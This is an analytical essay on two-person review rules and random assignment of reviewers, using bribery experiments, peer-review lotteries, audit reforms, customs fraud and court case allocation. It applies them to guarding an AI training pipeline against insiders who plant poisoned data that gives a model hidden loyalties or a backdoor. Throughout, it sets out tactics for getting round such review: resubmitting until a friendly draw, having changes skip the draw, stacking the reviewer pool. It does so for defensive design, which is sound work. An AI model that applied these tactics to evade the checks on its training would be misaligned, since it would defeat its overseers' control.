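*The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (Horten, 2018), a student seminar paper, reports a bribery experiment with 177 people in Passau that isolates the effect of talking. Two officials both had to accept a bribe for it to work, and the groups changed after each of the five rounds. Some pairs could chat for 30 seconds before deciding, and others couldn't. Talking barely changed how often individual officials accepted bribes (50% without chat and 52% with it), but the share of bribes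 that both officials accepted was 25% without chat and 41% with it.

Without chat, the pairs behaved as independent reviewers would, since 50% of 50% is 25%. With chat, the correlation between the two officials' behavior rose from about zero to nearly 0.6. The officials were no more corrupt individually, but the second one provided much less protection. The experiment was not peer reviewed and rewarded its participants with snacks, so it should be repeated before anyone relies on the numbers.

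Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, put the second person on the briber's side instead. Adding a second briber made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated. According to Horten, the two bribers had to agree but could not communicate. Repetition may therefore help colluders only if they can coordinate, although the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure. In a training pipeline, the bribers' counterparts would be two people who must both sponsor a change before it reaches a reviewer.

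People can also coordinate without discussing anything. In the 2015 paper *The Collaborative Roots of Corruption*, Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi had one player roll a die in private and report the number to a second player, who then rolled and reported too. Both earned money if the numbers matched, and more for higher numbers. Honest players would match one time in six, but these pairs reported a match about four times in five. People who rolled and reported both numbers alone reported fewer matches, so having a partner seems to have made lying easier.

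The first player could invite the second to lie through the report alone. A reviewer who sees that a colleague has approved a dubious change may take it as a similar invitation. Organizations could therefore have each reviewer record a decision before seeing the others' decisions or talking to them. They would lose little, because honest reviewers could still compare notes afterwards, as long as the log kept their first decisions.

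### Factions that need no bargain

Tirole's supervisor cares only about his income, and the officials in the laboratory weren't serving a cause or following a commander's orders. Xing and Brian don't discuss factions either. The following extension to shared aims and orders is the author's own reasoning, and none of these works tests it.

Suppose two reviewers both want a planning model to treat a certain commander's word as final. Each values the change at 10 and counts the risk of punishment for signing as a loss of 2. If one signs, the other gains 8 by signing too and nothing by refusing, because the change needs both signatures. The approval is itself the reward, so neither has to wait for a favour in return and neither gains by cheating. The unravelling argument therefore doesn't apply, and the two can collude in a single round even if they will never meet again. Each needs only enough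 confidence that the other will sign. With these numbers, any chance above 20% is enough, because a reviewer who signs loses 2 either way and gains 10 if the other signs too.

Several defences against deals are therefore weaker. Splitting up a pair ends an exchange of favours, but if the two share an aim, it helps only when the new reviewer has different loyalties. Penalties may also deter less, because officers who expect their faction to take power also expect it to control the prosecutors. A conference, by contrast, can punish colluders whether or not their papers are accepted.

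Recruiting by asking is still dangerous for people with a shared aim, because an officer who asks the wrong colleague gives him evidence, just as the first reviewer does by sending his submission number. The officer may be able to avoid asking by submitting the poisoned data and seeing who reviews it. A sympathetic reviewer may recognize what the data does and approve it, and if an honest one objects, the officer can call it a mistake and withdraw it. Offices could make this harder by investigating withdrawn and rejected changes as well as approved ones, especially if the same author keeps making similar mistakes.

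When a superior orders reviewers to sign, he enforces the order himself. Suppose signing leaves a reviewer worse off by 2, as before, but refusing would lose him a promotion worth 5. He signs, even if he dislikes the change and will never review another. The superior doesn't have to search for a partner, because he knows who the reviewers are, and he can check the log to see whether they obeyed. If he can also choose who will review the change, he can pick the reviewers who would lose the most by refusing.

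The superior's main weakness is that his order gives each reviewer evidence against him. But a careful superior will hint rather than put anything in writing, and a complaint that goes up the same chain of command will probably hurt the person who makes it. Reviewers are more likely to report an order if someone outside that chain can investigate it and protect their careers. In the example, that protection has to make up for most of the lost promotion, because a reviewer who would still lose more than 2 by refusing is better off signing.

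The bribery evidence matters most when a faction doesn't have enough signatures. If two members share an aim and the rule requires a third approval, they may have to bribe a reviewer who doesn't care about their cause. That reviewer risks not being paid after signing, and they risk being reported. But if they will need the same reviewer's signature again next month, they have good reason to pay.

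## Random assignment of reviewers

Random assignment means choosing the reviewers of each change by lot from a pool of people who are cleared, qualified and available to review it, so that neither the reviewers nor the change's author can arrange the pairing. Two engineers who have promised to approve each other's work can do so only if the draw happens to pair them. A director who knows which two officers would never refuse him can't choose them as reviewers.

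### The chance that a faction gets both seats

Suppose the pool has N people, and k of them belong to a faction. A computer picks two people, with every pair equally likely. The chance that the first is a faction member is k/N. If so, k − 1 members remain among N − 1 people, and the chance that the second is also a member is (k − 1)/(N − 1). The chance that the faction supplies both reviewers is therefore

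k(k − 1) / (N(N − 1))

If 6 people in a pool of 40 are colluding, the chance that two randomly assigned reviewers both belong to the group is 30/1,560, or 1.9%. If one of the six wrote the change and can't review it, the chance falls to 1.3%. An author who could choose his own reviewers would need only two colluding colleagues to get the change approved every time.

The chance grows roughly with the square of the faction's share of the pool:

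| Faction members in a pool of 40 | Both seats in one draw | Both seats at least once in 50 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13% | 6% |
| 6 | 1.9% | 62% |
| 12 | 8.5% | 99% |
| 20 | 24% | almost 100% |
| 30 | 56% | almost 100% |

The pool size, N, should count only the people who could spot something wrong with a given change. An office may have 40 cleared reviewers, but perhaps only five of them understand the code that scores the model's answers during training. If two of those five belong to the faction, its chance of getting both seats is 10%. Requiring a third reviewer helps a lot when the pool is large. If 6 of 40 reviewers belong to the faction, its chance of filling all three seats is 0.2%.

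### Trying again

A 1.9% chance is reassuring only if the faction gets one try. If it submits its change 50 times and each submission gets a new, independent draw, the chance that it gets both seats at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.019)^50, or about 62%. The chance reaches 50% after about 36 attempts. A busy pipeline could produce that many changes in a few weeks.

Each failed attempt is dangerous for the faction because at least one honest reviewer sees the change. If one failed attempt in ten leads to a report that ends the plot, the faction has only about a 16% chance of being assigned the reviewers it needs before that happens, however long it keeps trying. If only one in a hundred does, the chance is 66%. The protection from random assignment therefore depends heavily on what the office does with refused changes.

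The office should record every refusal, with the author's name, the reviewers' reasons and the files. A resubmitted change should go back to the reviewers who refused it, perhaps with an additional one, because a fresh draw would give the faction another chance at friendly reviewers. The author also has to hand over the final files before the draw, or he could wait for friendly reviewers and then swap in the poisoned data. If he can find out who the reviewers are before they start reading, a withdrawal should count as a refusal. Otherwise he could withdraw after every unlucky draw and try again without any honest person having seen the change.

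These rules are easy to apply to an identical file but much harder to apply to a disguised one, because two datasets can teach a model the same allegiance without sharing a sentence. Someone therefore has to compare rejected changes with later ones from the same author and that author's close colleagues, and even a careful person will miss some matches.

### A lottery that allows for expertise

A plain lottery gives everyone in the pool the same chance of reviewing any change, though they are rarely equally qualified to review it. Large computer science conferences have the same problem when they assign thousands of papers. They usually score how well each reviewer matches each paper, based on the reviewer's past work and bids (stated preferences for which papers to review), and choose the assignment with the highest total score. A reviewer who knows the method can use bids to get a particular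 paper.

Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) simulated reviewers bidding to get a particular paper in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*. They added invented bids to data from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference. The reviewer with the eighth-best match to a paper never got it without bidding, but could guarantee getting it with the right bids. Even the hundredth-best match could get it more than a quarter of the time.

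Their remedy is a lottery with a cap. A linear program, which is a standard way to maximize a total within limits, first works out the chance that each reviewer should have of getting each paper. It makes the expected total similarity as high as possible under three conditions:

- every paper gets its full number of reviewers;
- no reviewer gets more papers than the agreed workload;
- no reviewer's chance of getting a particular paper exceeds the cap.

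The program then turns these chances into an actual assignment. Suppose reviewers A and B each have a 50% chance of getting each of two papers, and each paper needs one reviewer. The program tosses one coin to decide whether A gets the first paper and B the second, or the other way round, because a separate toss for each paper might give both to A. In larger cases, it finds similar loops of reviewers and papers linked by uncertain chances. Each toss settles at least one of these chances, and the program repeats the process until none are left. It weights the tosses so that each reviewer's overall chance of getting each paper is exactly the one set by the linear program.

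The ICLR data covered 2,435 reviewers and 911 papers, with three reviewers per paper. With a cap of 50%, the lottery kept 90.8% of the highest possible total similarity and took about 41 seconds on an eight-core computer.

A 50% cap on each reviewer's chance of selection would be far too loose for a two-person rule. No one could guarantee himself a seat, but four conspirators who look like the best matches for a change would each get a 50% chance. Those chances add up to two, so the faction would fill both seats every time. With six conspirators, any cap of a third or more has the same result. The office therefore has to set the cap well below 2/k, where k is the size of the largest faction it wants to guard against. In a pool of 40, the lowest possible cap is 5%, which gives everyone the same chance.

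### Keeping linked reviewers apart

Capping each reviewer's chance of getting a paper doesn't control how often two friends get the same one. If each has a 50% chance of getting a paper, the chance that both get it could be anything from zero to 50%, depending on how the program makes the draw. Organizers may therefore want to limit the chance that particular pairs review the same paper.

Jecmen and colleagues prove that finding the best assignment under arbitrary limits on pairs is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The proof uses a puzzle called three-dimensional matching, which is known to be hard. In one example, there are ten pilots, ten navigators and ten aircraft, with a list of acceptable combinations of one of each. The puzzle is to find ten combinations on the list that use every person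 and aircraft exactly once. If the pilots and navigators are reviewers and the aircraft are papers, limits on pairs can reproduce any such list. A fast method for assigning reviewers would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly.

Banning pairs of reviewers from the same institution is much easier, because the program doesn't have to track each pair. It only has to ensure that each reviewer's chances of getting a given paper add up to no more than 1 across the institution. During the draw, it shifts chances between colleagues where it can and never lets the institution's total exceed 1, so at most one of them gets the paper.

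The ban reduced similarity very little on the ICLR data. Jecmen and colleagues put reviewers into random groups of 15 and found that keeping group members apart caused no further loss of similarity. When they used three groups of 811, they still kept 99.1% of the score that the capped lottery achieved without the ban. But the data didn't include reviewers' real institutions. Real colleagues often share a specialty, so separating them could reduce similarity more than separating randomly grouped reviewers did.

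A small review office needn't worry much about NP-hardness. A pool of 40 reviewers has only 780 possible pairs, so for a single change a computer can cross out every forbidden pair and draw at random from the rest. Assignment becomes difficult when the office has to assign many changes at once and balance everyone's workload. Crossing out pairs could also keep apart reviewers from the same service or agency, but not those linked by a friendship or secret society that the office doesn't know about.

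### The cost in review quality

The 90.8% figure is about predicted matches, and a slightly worse match may not produce a noticeably worse review. Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies*, checked this with reviews from a privacy workshop with 95 papers and from AAAI 2022, a conference with 8,450 papers and 3,145 reviewers. Both had used the capped lottery. Because the lottery could have produced many different assignments, they could estimate how good a best-match system's reviews would have been by giving extra weight to the reviews that system would have been more likely to produce. They found that the lottery reduced review quality only very slightly.

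They measured quality by asking reviewers how expert and confident they were, which is quite different from measuring whether a reviewer would catch sabotage. They also found that giving reviewers' past work more weight relative to their bids led to better reviews. This would help a military review office, because a faction can more easily volunteer to review a change than invent ten years of relevant work.

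Xu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) point out in *A One-Size-Fits-All Approach to Improving Randomness in Paper Assignment* that using the same probability cap for everyone also wastes some randomness. In their example, one subject has three papers and three equally good reviewers, another has two of each, and each paper needs one reviewer. The cap can't go below 50% without bringing outsiders into the smaller subject. The program may then use 50% chances in the larger subject too, though giving each reviewer a one-third chance would be just as good for quality and harder to manipulate.

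Xu and colleagues solve this by giving each additional bit of probability for the same reviewer and paper a little less weight than the last, so the program spreads the chances among similarly qualified people. In their tests on data from two conferences, this made assignments more random with a small loss of quality. The method can't help a specialty with only two qualified reviewers, who will review every change together whatever the program does.

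### Italian mayors lose their choice of auditor

The best evidence on lotteries outside peer review comes from Italian municipalities, which need an auditor to certify their budgets. The mayor's majority on the council used to choose the auditor, who also advised the mayor. The auditor served a three-year term, which the council could renew once. In August 2011, during the European debt crisis, the national government replaced this choice with a lottery. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compares towns that got a randomly chosen auditor early with towns that were still waiting for one. The date depended on when the old auditor's term ended, which mayors couldn't change. The main sample covers 5,603 municipalities from 2007 to 2015.

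The prefecture, a local office of the interior ministry, uses a computer to draw three names for each post, and the town has to approach them in order. About 20% of the people drawn first turned the job down, mostly because they lived too far away, but fewer than 3% of towns needed a new draw. The law requires more experience for larger towns. An auditor for a town of 15,000 or more must have been an accountant for ten years and a municipal auditor at least twice.

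A military office could copy the ordered list, so that replacing a reviewer who declines doesn't require a new draw that someone might influence. A faction would still benefit if its own members always accepted while other reviewers sometimes declined. In the pool of 40 with 6 conspirators, if honest reviewers declined one request in five, the faction's chance of getting both seats would rise from 1.9% to about 2.8%.

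The lottery almost eliminated the ties between mayors and auditors. The share of auditors who lived in the town they audited fell from 31% to under 1%. Reappointments fell from 57% to 1%, and the share of auditors with the same surname as a local politician fell from 7% to 1%. The average journey from the auditor's home town rose from 17 minutes to more than an hour.

Towns' budgets also improved. Net surpluses rose by about €16 per resident, or 8%, and debt repayments rose by about 9%. Towns did this without cutting spending. They collected over 20% more property tax on homes whose owners lived elsewhere, with no detectable change in tax rates, and the increase was larger where more buildings had been missing from the tax records. Mayors seem to have become less willing to tolerate tax evasion. Neighbouring towns that were still waiting for a random auditor improved about 60% as much, perhaps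 because they expected to get one too.

Vannutelli investigated why the lottery worked. About 60% of the auditors on the new list had never audited a municipality, and in towns with fewer than 5,000 people, nearly all of the improvement came from these newcomers. But larger towns, where the law allowed only experienced auditors, also improved, so newcomers can't be the whole explanation. The effect was larger when the new auditor lived at least an hour away. It was also larger where the previous auditor had been in a first term and could still hope for reappointment. According to a newer abstract of the study, the effect also increased with the auditor's expertise.

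Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020) studied the same reform in *Auditors' Conflict of Interest*, but found that reported surpluses got worse and more towns showed official signs of financial distress. They think the new auditors simply made towns report their finances more honestly. To support this, they used Benford's law, which predicts how often each digit should come first in naturally occurring numbers. In central and southern Italy, towns' accounts moved closer to that pattern after the reform, which suggests less manipulation. Vannutelli repeated their analysis and thinks their results most likely differ from hers because they included five regions with special powers, which she left out.

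The two studies found opposite effects on surpluses and both counted theirs as a success, which is slightly worrying. The evidence that random assignment broke ties is much firmer. Barone and colleagues also found that reappointments fell from 57% to 0.3%, though such a fall is nearly guaranteed when about 22,000 people join the list. In a pool of 40, each reviewer would still get about one in twenty of a given colleague's changes, so the same people would keep meeting.

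The reform also made several changes at once. It took the choice of auditor away from the mayor, nearly abolished second terms and opened the job to outsiders. An honest, distant ministry might have achieved much the same by picking auditors by hand. The study therefore shows the value of taking the choice away from the person under review, but it is weaker evidence for randomness in particular.

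In December 2019, large municipalities negotiating with the government over fiscal measures regained the right to appoint the heads of their audit committees. A programme director who disliked a review lottery might seek a similar compromise, in which he appoints the lead reviewer and the others are drawn by lot.

### The pollution audits in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting factories must submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. The factories originally chose and paid the auditors themselves, and a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), less than it cost to take the measurements. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the state regulator that changed this system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random.

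They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditors a flat fee from a central fund. An independent agency also repeated 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy, as measured by these repeat visits.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, presumably because implausibly low readings would attract attention. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%, or 23 percentage points. The factories then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors can't explain the improvement.

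Duflo and colleagues introduced the measures as a package and say that the experiment can't separate the effect of random assignment from the effects of the others. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. The measures probably depended on each other. Random assignment stopped a factory from replacing an honest auditor, but only the repeat visits gave a lazy auditor a reason to climb the chimney.

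A review office can fairly easily copy the central pay and the lottery. Repeat checks are harder to copy, because an inspector can measure a chimney's emissions again, but no instrument can measure what loyalties a dataset would train into a model. The nearest equivalents are to plant known bad examples among the changes and to have a second pair of reviewers check a random sample of approved changes. Without such checks, a lottery may only spread careless approvals more evenly.

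Neither the Italian nor the Indian study tested a two-person rule. Most Italian towns have a single auditor, and both studies examined the tie between an auditor and the person under audit, which corresponds to the tie between a reviewer and the person who wrote a change in a training pipeline. Estimates of how lotteries affect collusion between two reviewers still rest mostly on arithmetic.

### Deals, shared aims and orders under a lottery

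A lottery is most useful against people who trade favours. In the earlier example, where an approval was worth 10 and cost 2, partners who always reviewed each other's changes could keep a bargain going if δ, the value of the next round relative to this one, was at least 0.2. Under a lottery with 40 people, each has only a 2 in 39 chance of getting the other's change. If a is that chance, a partner who has to pay the cost of 2 now will do so only if

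8aδ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2

With a = 2/39, δ must be at least 0.83. This calculation is generous to the colluders, because one friendly approval helps little if the other reviewer refuses. Xing and Brian favour a capped lottery because colluders can't tell whether a partner cheated or was just unlucky. The same reasoning would apply if authors never learned who reviewed their changes.

Still, colleagues who expect to review each other's changes every week for years could easily value a benefit next week at more than 83% of the same benefit this week. They can also bring more people into the agreement. Six people who all promise to approve one another's work are as likely to fill both reviewer seats as a faction of six.

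An author can also find out who his reviewers are after the draw and offer them a deal. Jecmen and colleagues say that their method doesn't address reviewers who collude after getting each other's papers. The office could hide the reviewers' names from the author, and from each other, until both have recorded a decision. That may work in a conference with thousands of reviewers, but it is less likely to work among 40 people who share a canteen.

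People with a shared aim don't need to bargain, so the draw formula gives their chances directly. A lottery's great advantage here is that the office doesn't have to know who belongs to the faction or ask anyone about their politics. Its weakness is that it mixes people only within the pool. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a political crisis has made 30 of the 40 reviewers disloyal, and a 90% chance that all 40 are loyal. A reviewer drawn at random then has a 7.5% chance of being disloyal. If the two reviewers' loyalties were independent, both would be disloyal 0.56% of the time. The lottery actually gives the faction both seats 5.6% of the time, ten times as often, because the crisis affects the whole pool at once.

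A lottery gives even less protection against orders. If every reviewer answers to the same director, he can wait for the draw and then give his order to whoever is chosen. But he can no longer pick his two most obedient officers. Suppose that 6 of the 40 reviewers would refuse and report him. The chance that at least one of them is drawn for any given change is 28%, and over five changes it is 81%. A director who needs only one bad change may accept that risk, and there is no such risk if nobody in the pool would dare to report him.

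Once a faction dominates the pool, random assignment favours it. A faction with 30 of the 40 people in the pool gets both seats 56% of the time, and both reviewers are honest only 6% of the time. An honest director who knew whom to trust would do better to choose the reviewers himself. Under a two-person rule, either reviewer can also block a change, so the faction could stop 94% of attempts to remove a backdoor it had already planted.

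Even six members in 40 could block 28% of such repairs. Conference organizers call a version of this torpedo reviewing, in which hostile reviewers try to get assigned a paper so they can reject it. An honest author whose repair is blocked would want a new draw, but the office has to refuse redraws so that a plotter can't keep asking until the draw is favorable. A fair compromise would be to let authors appeal to a larger, randomly chosen panel that sees the original refusal and its reasons. A small faction would rarely have a majority on such a panel, though a dominant one usually would.

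Whoever grants clearances, hires for the review office or chooses who goes on the list of qualified people can therefore undermine random assignment slowly, by filling the pool with people they favor. Rigging the draw itself is quicker. Officials did this at Madagascar's main port, where computers were supposed to assign customs inspectors at random.

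## Who controls the random draw

Much of the power that a lottery takes from authors and directors passes to whoever runs the draw, whoever decides who is in the pool that day, and whoever decides which changes enter the draw. A faction that controls either of these decisions or the draw itself can often get the reviewers it wants while everyone else believes chance picked them. In that respect, a rigged lottery is worse than a director who openly picks his friends, because people are less likely to ask why the same reviewers keep being chosen.

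### Madagascar's main port

The best evidence comes from *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021), which uses records from 2015 to 2018 from the port of Toamasina in Madagascar. Customs brings in 48% of the country's tax revenue, mostly through this port, where about 16 inspectors worked in a typical year. Importers hire brokers to declare each shipment's contents and value. The customs software was supposed to send each new declaration to whichever logged-in inspector had the fewest waiting. Fast inspectors would get more work, but brokers would not be able to choose their inspector.

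If the software followed this rule, an inspector who cleared 6% of all declarations in a half-year should have cleared about 6% of each broker's. The average broker filed 173 declarations in that time, so the inspector should have cleared about ten of them, though he might have cleared 14 by luck. To separate luck from tampering, Chalendard and colleagues simulated each half-year's assignments 10,000 times for each of 1,000 slightly different estimates of how fast the inspectors worked. They flagged an inspector-broker pair if the pair's real count was higher than 99% of the simulated counts under at least 99% of those estimates.

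Flagged pairs handled 10.3% of declarations between January 2015 and November 2017. Chalendard and colleagues also ran the test on imports where people had little reason to cheat. They flagged none of the declarations for untaxed imports and only 1% of those from trusted importers whose goods the inspectors didn't check.

The flagged declarations carried higher taxes and were more likely to understate the value of the goods, yet inspectors were easier on them. When an inspector's share of a broker's declarations was 10 percentage points higher than it should have been, he cleared them about 20% faster. He was also 2.8 percentage points less likely to report fraud, which inspectors reported in 8% of declarations on average. Chalendard and colleagues estimate that without the excess pairing, tax revenue would have been 26% higher on the flagged declarations and 3% higher for the port as a whole.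 Two inspectors accounted for 55% of the loss in a typical half-year.

Most of the tampering seems to have happened in the IT department, since the software's first assignments already broke the rule. The port manager could reassign declarations and did so for 6% of them, which made the excess pairing worse. An outside auditor noticed that someone was using the system's administrator account several times a day, when a few times a year would be normal, and saw long queues outside the office of the head of IT. Chalendard and colleagues never observed a bribe and inferred the manipulation from these patterns and from interviews. When they showed the port manager their early results, he admitted that the manipulation was common.

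The inspectors who cost the state the most also looked like good performers. They collected more tax per declaration than their colleagues because the scheme brought them the most valuable shipments. A review office that rewards people for reviewing important changes quickly could misjudge its reviewers in the same way.

### A third party takes over the draw

Customs punished several inspectors and suspended the head of IT. On November 18, 2017, it handed the draw to GasyNet, a company that already analysed risks for customs. GasyNet used its own software, and excess pairing fell almost to zero.

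The scheme returned about four months later. People in the customs IT department had found a way to keep some declarations from reaching GasyNet, so that they could still go to the preferred inspectors. In all, 1,275 of 17,736 declarations, or 7.2%, never entered GasyNet's draw. Among those that did, there was hardly any excess pairing except during a period of inspectors' strikes. The scheme survived without corrupting GasyNet because its members could decide which declarations GasyNet received.

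Only 36% of the missing declarations went to flagged pairs, since the bypass also affected shipments from brokers outside the scheme. But tax revenue on that 36% would have been about 130% higher without the corruption. Chalendard and colleagues estimate the loss for the port as a whole at 2.6% of revenue, almost as much as before the reform. They call these estimates crude, and the reform wasn't a controlled experiment.

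GasyNet identified the missing declarations by comparing its own list each day with the list of declarations that had cleared customs. Better IT infrastructure eventually helped customs stop the manipulation. According to the World Bank's *Five operational lessons from new research on corruption in customs*, stopping it also took political support because the managers behind the reform faced strikes and personal threats.

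Letting 7.2% of changes skip the random draw would be much more dangerous in a training pipeline than it sounds, because the faction chooses which changes skip it. With 6 conspirators in a pool of 40, the faction has a 1.9% chance of getting both reviewer seats in a random draw, but a 100% chance if it assigns the reviewers itself. The faction may also need to succeed only once, with a single poisoned dataset, while smugglers have to repeat the trick for shipment after shipment.

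The operator of a review lottery should therefore work for neither the programme director nor the supplier whose engineers write the changes. Someone also needs a complete list of changes from a source outside the review office. At the port, goods had to clear customs before they could leave, which produced a second list. The nearest equivalent in a training pipeline is the computing cluster's record of the files used in a training run. An outside team could compare the checksums of those files with those of the files that entered the draw, and stop the release if any file had skipped it. The cluster's administrators could falsify their record, so the outside team should get its copy as the run happens.

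Exemptions also need to be counted. An office may reasonably let spelling corrections or urgent repairs skip the draw, but whoever decides which changes qualify then has the same power to bypass it as Madagascar's IT department. Sending a random sample of exempt changes to full review would make that power riskier to abuse.

### Checking for reviewers who meet an author too often

A review office could run a version of the customs test on its own records. Suppose 40 people both write and review changes, and each writes 60 changes a year. A plain lottery picks two reviewers for each change from the other 39. Each colleague then has a 2 in 39 chance of being picked to review a given change, and should review about three of an author's 60.

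Suppose one reviewer got ten of an author's changes. That would not by itself be strong evidence that someone rigged the draw. The chance of ten or more is about one in 1,100 for that pair, but the office has 1,560 combinations of an author and a reviewer, so a fair draw would produce one or two such pairs every year.

| Changes by one author that one reviewer gets in a year | Chance for a particular pair | Pairs expected in the whole office |
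|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 1 in 89 | 18 |
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,100 | 1.4 |
| 12 or more | 1 in 22,000 | 0.07 |
| 13 or more | 1 in 111,000 | 0.01 |

If the office investigates only pairs that reach 13, an unrigged lottery will cause a false alarm about once in 70 years. If the lottery is weighted towards experts, the office should record each reviewer's intended chance of being assigned each change, then use those chances to simulate the year thousands of times, much as Chalendard and colleagues did.

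Under a two-person rule, the office should also count how often each author gets the same two reviewers together. This should be rare, because there are 741 possible pairs for each change. If any author gets the same pair four times in a year, the office should investigate, since a fair lottery would produce even one such case across the whole office in only about one year in 22.

A patient faction can stay below both thresholds. If one of its six members writes the changes, the other five can form ten different pairs of reviewers. The faction could rig ten draws, using each pair once. Each of the five would then review about seven of the author's changes instead of three, which wouldn't reach either threshold. Counting pairs also can't reveal a single rigged draw. The statistical check is useful against people who trade favours all year, but a faction that needs only one bad change could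 easily escape it.

### Judges and their cases

Courts have long dealt with this problem. Macfarlane (2024) explains that random assignment in American federal courts prevents judges from choosing particular cases and parties from choosing their judge.

Scholars had generally assumed that the three-judge panels of the federal appeals courts were random too. Chilton and Levy (2015) tested this in *Challenging the Randomness of Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals*, using 10,364 panels from the 12 regional courts over five years. They simulated random assignment 100,000 times, with each judge sitting about as often as in the actual court, and compared the number of Republican appointees on the real and simulated panels.

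In four of the 12 courts, the real panels differed from the random ones by an amount that chance would produce less than 10% of the time. If all 12 courts assigned judges randomly, about one would fail such a loose test, and the chance of four or more failing would be less than 3%. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, differed most. It had 505 panels with no Republican appointee, compared with 442 predicted by the simulation, and 900 with exactly one, compared with 999 predicted.

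Chilton and Levy think the departures from randomness probably come from holidays, judges who must step aside from a case, the preferences of semi-retired judges, and efforts to avoid giving anyone several weeks of hearings in a row. They don't suspect anyone of cheating. They counted the same three judges sitting in the morning and the afternoon as two panels, which may have exaggerated the evidence, but some of it remained when they counted panels differently. Levy later argued in *Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals* that courts can have good reasons to depart from randomness. A review office will too, but unless it records the reason each time it replaces a reviewer, it won't be able to distinguish routine replacements from deliberate manipulation.

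Court officials have sometimes steered cases to advance a cause. In the 1960s, Elbert Tuttle, chief judge of the Fifth Circuit in the American South, arranged panels so that each had at least two liberal judges who would enforce school desegregation, according to Wiggin's *How fair are appellate panel selections*, an article from a law firm. Many people would sympathize with his aim, but an officer who rigs a review lottery will probably feel just as sure that his own aim is right.

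Prosecutors in North Macedonia accused the former president of Skopje's criminal court of choosing the judges for at least 40 cases between 2013 and 2016 that software was supposed to allocate, the news site Meta.mk reported. They alleged that he gave clerks written and spoken orders to assign cases by hand. A court convicted him, and he went to prison in February 2022. Later that month, the Supreme Court overturned the verdict and sent the case back for trial, according to MIA's *Criminal Court ex-president Vladimir Panchevski to be released from prison* (2022). The accusation is therefore unproven, but the alleged method would work in many review offices, where a superior can tell whoever operates the software what to do.

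Bulgaria's Supreme Judicial Council confirmed failures in a random draw after people raised concerns about how a Sofia court had picked the judge for a bank's insolvency case. The record of the first selection had never reached the council. The court blamed its internet connection, but the council found no evidence for this, according to BTA's *Check Finds Failure in Court Case Random Distribution System*. If operators can repeat a draw whenever its record is missing, they can deliberately lose records until they get the result they want.

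A superior may also undo a draw afterwards. EU Law Radar's *Case C-159/25, Rowicz* describes a Polish case now before the EU's Court of Justice. The case began after a Warsaw court's governing college removed a judge from cases she already had. The referring court says this broke the national rules. It also raises the problem of allocation software that the executive owns and outsiders may not inspect.

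Critics in Hungary have focused on who sets the rules. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *New study on case allocation in courts* recommends that court leaders who evaluate judges should not also allocate cases. For the same reason, whoever writes reviewers' appraisals should not control a review lottery. Hungary's supreme court publishes its allocation logs every week, but the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2023) had to file a freedom of information request for the software's specification. Outsiders need to know the exact method to check whether the judge listed in the log should have got the case.

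### A draw that outsiders can check

Outsiders can check a draw if the operator fixes everything else before the random number exists. Thomson (2023), in *Verifiable Random Selection*, proposes a procedure of this kind. Adapted to a review office, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The office commits to the list of changes, the pool for each change, any forbidden pairs and the exact method of selection.
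2. It names a public random number that doesn't exist yet, such as the one due at noon tomorrow.
3. When the number appears, a computer combines it with each reviewer's label to produce a long code for each person. It sorts the codes and takes the first two people who may review together.
4. An auditor with the same lists repeats the calculation, which has to give the same two names.

The pool has to be labelled before the operator sees the random number. Otherwise he could relabel it and rerun the calculation in private until it favoured his friends. If 6 of the 40 people in the pool were conspiring with him, about one labelling in 52 would give them both seats, and a computer could find one almost instantly. The method also has to leave nothing to the operator's judgement. Brandão (2021), in *Randomness Beacon Applications*, notes that public randomness makes a process auditable only if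 the procedure is also precisely specified and always gives the same result from the same inputs.

A military office can't publish the names of its cleared reviewers, but it can publish a checksum of the list. It should first add a long, secret random string to the file, or an outsider could guess likely lists and see whether their checksums match. Later, the office gives the list and the string to a cleared auditor, who confirms that they produce the published checksum. Someone who submits a change and knows the pool might try to work out their reviewers from the public number used in the draw. To prevent this, the office can mix a second secret string into the draw, as long as it commits to that string before the number appears.

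The random number could come from the public randomness beacon run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the U.S. Commerce Department. About once a minute, the beacon issues 512 random bits with a time stamp and a digital signature. The beacon links each release to earlier ones through a chain of checksums, so altering an old number would break the chain. NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* lists assigning court cases to random judges as one possible use.

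However, NIST belongs to the executive branch, so its beacon gives less assurance against a president or someone acting for him. The office could combine it with beacons from other organizations, such as the one at the University of Colorado. In NIST's draft design, each pulse commits the beacon to its next random value, so no operator can wait to see the others' numbers and then choose his own. The combined result is then unpredictable if at least one operator is honest. A dishonest operator could still refuse to publish a number he disliked, and beacons run by honest operators sometimes fail. The Colorado beacon succeeded in 99.7% of attempts in its first 40 days, according to Quantum Computing Report. The office should therefore decide beforehand what happens if a number is missing, and investigate if numbers are often missing. It should never let the operator declare a technical fault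 and start again.

With such a draw, reviewers need to trust the operator less. The operator can still refuse to run it or leak the names, but can't secretly pick the winners. The method can also detect a single rigged draw, which the statistical check would miss, but only if someone actually repeats the calculation.

### An honest draw from a bad pool

These safeguards cannot prove that the pool has not been stacked. The commitment shows that nobody altered the list after the office fixed it, but not how people got onto the list. A fair draw would pass every audit even if a faction had filled half the pool.

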